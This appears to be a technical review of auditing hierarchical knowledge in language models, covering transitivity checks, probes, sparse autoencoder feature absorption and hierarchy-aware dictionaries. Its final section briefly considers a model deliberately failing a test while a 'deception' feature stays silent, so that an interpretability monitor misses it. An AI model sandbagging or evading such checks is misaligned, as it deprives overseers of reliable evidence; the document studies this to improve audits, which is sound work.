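There are 4,096 ways to answer twelve yes-or-no questions. Of these, 219 obey both rules, but only one is correct. A model that answered at random would obey both rules about 5% of the time.

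A transitivity breach shows that at least one of three answers is wrong, but not which one. It may not even show that if the model is unsure. For degrees of belief, transitivity requires only that

$$P(\text{Osaka in Eastern Asia}) \ge P(\text{Osaka in Japan}) + P(\text{Japan in Eastern Asia}) - 1$$

If a model assigns a probability of 90% to each of two links, it should assign at least 80% to the conclusion. If it assigns 60% to each link, it only has to assign 20% to the conclusion, so it could answer "yes" to both links and "no" to the conclusion without being incoherent. Probabilities averaged over several wordings are therefore better evidence than single answers.

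The antisymmetry count also works for part-of chains, but the transitivity count works only if every link is of the same type, as in Proietti and Lenci's example of a feather, a wing and a bird.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) gives an example of inconsistent answers about containment. When asked which city in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railway began in, a model correctly answered Belfast, "which is located in Waldo County". When asked directly whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered "no". After the researchers added a passage that cast doubt on Belfast's location and placed Burnham Junction in the county, the model changed its answer to Burnham Junction. The first answer may overstate what the model had learned because the question already supplied the county, so an audit should avoid questions that contain the link it is testing.

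### Adding a probe and an intervention

The auditor could use the concept vectors of Sakata and colleagues, which have labels such as "part-of:Japan", as the probe. Sakata and colleagues' maps connect only neighbouring levels, so the auditor would also need maps from cities to regions, from cities to continents and from countries to continents. The training examples should not include any of the places under test. Cao, Yamada and colleagues describe an early study of BERT in which a probe for kind-of pairs was over 90% accurate when only the broader word was absent from its training examples, but under 60% when both words were absent.

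| Model's answer | Probe's reading | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The information is present, but the answer may not depend on it |
| Wrong | Right | The information is present, but the model didn't use it for this question |
| Right | Wrong | The probe has probably failed |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | The model may have a false belief, if other wordings give the same result |

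The pattern in the second row may have an ordinary explanation, such as a confusing question or information that becomes available too late in the layers to affect the answer. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to establish deception.

Similarity between vectors is a poor substitute for a probe. *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on nested categories. The model generally got better at picking the right parents and children from competing options, while scores based on the similarity of its vectors fell steadily.

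In the last step, the auditor could intervene by making the swap from Japan to France described earlier, then add France, Western Europe and Europe to the list of places and ask all 42 questions. If the model's answers now put Osaka in all three new containers and none of the three old ones, the auditor can conclude that these judgements are connected, at least for this city and these prompts.

If the edited model puts Osaka in France but not in Europe, and the edit started at an early enough layer, the original answers were probably consistent only because each was correct on its own. Researchers have tried each of these steps on hierarchies, but apparently no one has tried them all on the same chain.

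### Extracting a model's own hierarchy

To audit more than a few chains, researchers first have to find out which links the model accepts. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, analysed about 100 million statements collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for over $14,000. A program asked the model for facts about one subject, then did the same for every new name in the answers. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), which presents the collection, argues that this method can find beliefs that researchers would not have thought to test.

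The statements include 6.6 million that assign something to a class and 2.1 million that use the relation "located in". About 75% of all the statements are accurate, and Ghosh and colleagues list inconsistency among the major problems.

The collection has another 1.9 million statements that use the relation "country" and 1.1 million that use "location". Before counting transitivity violations, an auditor would have to decide which of these express containment. The program also merged classes and relations with similar names, so some violations could come from the merging rather than the model. It still left "person" and "human" as separate classes.

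GPT-4.1 also generated a taxonomy for the collection, with separate top-level branches for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. But in a sample of 1,000 entries, 60% belonged under humanities, 24% under arts and only 0.2% under science. Ghosh and colleagues see this as evidence of a "twofold worldview". That is a lot to infer from the result, because a taxonomy isn't a prediction of how many entries each branch will contain.

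Another approach looks for the taxonomy inside the model. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) identified the sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that affected the model's answers about the class, order and family of each of 26 animals. The features for an animal's class were generally a subset of those for its order, which were generally a subset of those for its family. When the researchers grouped animals by how many family-level features they shared, they recovered the classes very accurately but made notable mistakes with orders and families. They left the experiment out of the main results because the model couldn't do the task reliably and steering it with these features worked poorly.

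### When the "animal" feature is silent on dogs

A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ into a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$, then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{h}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_d\,\mathbf{z}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, $\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$, so that only a few features are active at once. An auditor would like one feature to be active on every animal and another on every dog.

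Larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrow ones. For example, a punctuation feature may be replaced by separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. This is fairly harmless if the auditor can find all the narrow features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a less obvious problem, in which a broad feature seems intact but fails to activate in some cases because a narrower feature has absorbed its role there.

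A two-feature example shows why training rewards this. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the model's direction for animals and $\mathbf{d}$ a perpendicular direction for what is specific to dogs, both of length 1. The hidden state is $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$ for a dog and $\mathbf{a}$ for any other animal. Chanin and colleagues consider autoencoders of this form, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

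$$z_{\text{animal}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((\mathbf{a}-\delta\mathbf{d})\cdot\mathbf{h}\big), \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = z_{\text{animal}}\,\mathbf{a} + z_{\text{dog}}\,(\mathbf{d}+\delta\mathbf{a})$$

For a dog, the animal feature has strength $1-\delta$ and the dog feature has strength 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}+\delta\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$, which is exact for any $\delta$. The reconstruction for other animals is exact too. Only the average sparsity penalty changes:

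$$p_{\text{dog}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other animal}}$$

If dogs make up 5% of inputs and other animals 15%, the penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) is 0.25 with no absorption and 0.20 with full absorption. Training therefore favours full absorption, where the animal feature does not activate on dogs. Many autoencoders require the vectors in $W_d$ to have length 1, which raises the penalty with full absorption to 0.22, still below 0.25.

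The hidden state for a dog contains the whole animal direction, and an ordinary probe could read it, but an auditor who looked only at the features might conclude that the model doesn't treat dogs as animals. If the auditor switched the animal feature off, the model would still treat dogs as animals, which might wrongly suggest that it doesn't use the category. Auditors usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, but this wouldn't reveal that the animal feature doesn't activate on dogs, since every example would be about an animal.

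### Measured absorption

Most measurements of absorption concern spelling, but the logic is the same, because every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with S but inactive on "short", where a feature for "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for an initial S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but the feature was about five times as strong. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S direction from it.

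"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds that others had published. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more of it. The paper describes its rates as underestimates because it counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive and one other feature is clearly responsible.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a score for partial absorption, in which the broad feature is still active but weaker. If $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ its vector and $\mathbf{p}$ the probe's direction, the score for one input is

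$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p} + \sum_{\text{main}} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

For a dog in the two-feature example, this equals $\delta$. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports average absorption scores of 24% to 36% for autoencoders at four layers of Gemma 2 2B. Transcoders, like the substitute model in the Dallas experiment, imitate a feed-forward layer. They scored 19% to 53%. The margins of error were mostly around 20 percentage points, so the differences between layers may not be meaningful.

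*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, not a child inside its parent as usually described. None of the 7,067 absorbing features in the study "lies below" its parent. But if "below" means that a feature is active only where its parent is, this result almost follows from the definition, because an absorbing feature is active where its parent is inactive. The result does show that a search for nested activation patterns will miss absorbed pairs.

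Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied real categories, but they use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a feature for fruit replaces those for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose $k$ fruits are active at once, and each has the shared fruit vector plus a perpendicular vector of length $\alpha$ of its own. Separate features reconstruct the total exactly and incur a penalty of $\lambda k$ (here $\lambda$ is the price of each active feature). A single fruit feature incurs a penalty of only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

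$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The formula never favours the single feature when $k=1$. This makes it less relevant to hierarchies in which siblings exclude each other, such as countries, since a city is normally in only one.

The researchers tested the theory on WordNet categories in Pythia-160M, a small open model. On new categories, the features' match to the parent relative to its children followed the predicted order (correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers). Randomly assembled categories didn't show this pattern. Adding a parent's direction to the hidden state made the model more likely to output the parent category, but adding a child's direction had just as much effect. The experiment therefore supports a direction shared by the family, but doesn't isolate a feature for the parent.

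### Dictionaries designed for hierarchies

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048 features and the largest with 65,536. Each had to reconstruct the hidden state using only its own features. Suppose the animal feature is in the smallest dictionary and the dog feature is only in a larger one. Activating the animal feature on a dog then reduces the smallest dictionary's squared error from 2 to 1, so training now favors keeping it active.

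With an average of 40 active features, the nested design had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. The nested design explained slightly less of the variation in hidden states (70%, against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. These drawbacks seem small for an auditor. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises a bigger concern, which is that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs, so two auditors could get different dictionaries from the same model.

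*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes matching pursuit, which picks the feature that best matches the hidden state, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on what is left. In a synthetic test with 11 parents, three of which had three children each, standard autoencoders absorbed parents into children. Nested dictionaries kept the levels apart but distorted the similarities between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the similarities, except when concepts at the same level were very similar.

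Matching pursuit did less well on a language model. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that in GPT-2 it reconstructed hidden states better than the other designs but had significantly more absorption and splitting than a standard autoencoder. The two-feature example suggests why. If the dictionary contains a feature pointing along $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$, that feature matches a dog better than $\mathbf{a}$ or $\mathbf{d}$ alone. Matching pursuit picks it first, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, so the animal feature does not activate.

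The Tree SAE study also shows that false parents are easy to find. Researchers often call one feature the parent of another if it is nearly always active when the other is. By that test, a feature with no clear meaning that was active on 20% of tokens was the parent of many others, and a feature for times of day and weekdays was the parent of one active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The study therefore also requires both features' vectors to point towards the child's concept, as measured by a separate probe.

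Their own design assigns each feature a parent and blocks the feature whenever its parent is inactive. It produced more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs did, and it had about as little absorption as nested dictionaries. Its main drawback is that many features are never active. It also has a drawback for audits, because the blocking rule would impose a tree on any model, so the tree alone isn't evidence that the model has one.

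*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data with a known hierarchy of 10,880 features in 128 trees. Researchers can therefore count every case a feature misses, which is rarely possible with a real model.

### Broader and narrower categories

Diera and Scherp used sparse autoencoder features to test how easy it is to remove information about a kind-of link. Their probe took the average hidden state over a sentence containing two words and labelled the pair as broader, narrower, synonyms, opposites or unrelated. For each relation in Llama 3.1 8B, they selected the 256 features that contributed most to that label. They then added these features to unrelated pairs and removed them from related ones.

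| | Second word is broader | Second word is narrower |
|---|---|---|
| Net share of unrelated pairs that gain the label when features are added | 69% | 75% |
| Share of pairs that lose the right label when features are removed | 35% | 41% |
| Change in the probe's margin when features are removed | −0.18 | −0.94 |

The margin is the right label's lead over its closest rival, in standardised units. Randomly chosen features had effects less than a tenth as large. Diera and Scherp conclude that information about broader categories is represented redundantly and is hard to suppress, while information about narrower categories depends on a small set of features that is easier to disrupt.

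The change in margin supports this, but the loss of correct labels supports it only weakly. Their probes on hidden states reached 75% accuracy for broader pairs and 84% for narrower ones. If the accuracies were similar here, removing the features made the probe lose just under half of its correct labels in both cases.

The paper also cites a test that swapped the two words in each pair. Accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs that were originally broader, and from 89% to 65% for pairs that were originally narrower. But swapping turns a narrower pair into a broader one, so the 65% measures how well the probe recognises broader pairs. The larger drop may just reflect that broader pairs are harder for the probe. The paper also uses the labels inconsistently. It gives "dog → animal" as an example of the broader relation when describing the data, but applies that label to "animal" followed by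 "dog" when describing the swapping test.

Absorption could produce the redundancy that Diera and Scherp describe. If features for dogs, cats and salmon each carry part of the animal direction, removing a few hundred features will leave much of it intact. They didn't test this, and they measured effects only on a probe, not on the model's output. Even so, an auditor who removes a few features and sees little change shouldn't conclude that the model doesn't use the category.

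### From hierarchies to safety audits

Researchers hope to use such methods to check whether a model is deceptive or biased, but Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption could undermine these checks. A "deception" feature might be active on most lies but inactive when a model deliberately fails a test, because a narrower feature has absorbed that case. This is an extrapolation from spelling and artificial data. It would also be hard to test, because there is no agreed list of kinds of deception comparable to WordNet's list of kinds of animals.

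Consistency checks are closer to practical use because they need only the model's answers. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested six models as judges of whether behaviour follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. A judge is inconsistent if its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the maximum of its verdicts on the individual rules. For example, a judge that finds that behaviour breaks one rule should also find that it breaks the set.

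The Model Spec ranks its rules in five levels of authority. When the researchers included these levels, inconsistency fell significantly for three of the six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but rose for some others. It remained a problem overall. In this hierarchy, a higher rule overrides a lower one but doesn't contain it, so the result doesn't show how the same models would handle Osaka and Asia. As with Osaka, a judge could pass the test by making the same mistake every time.
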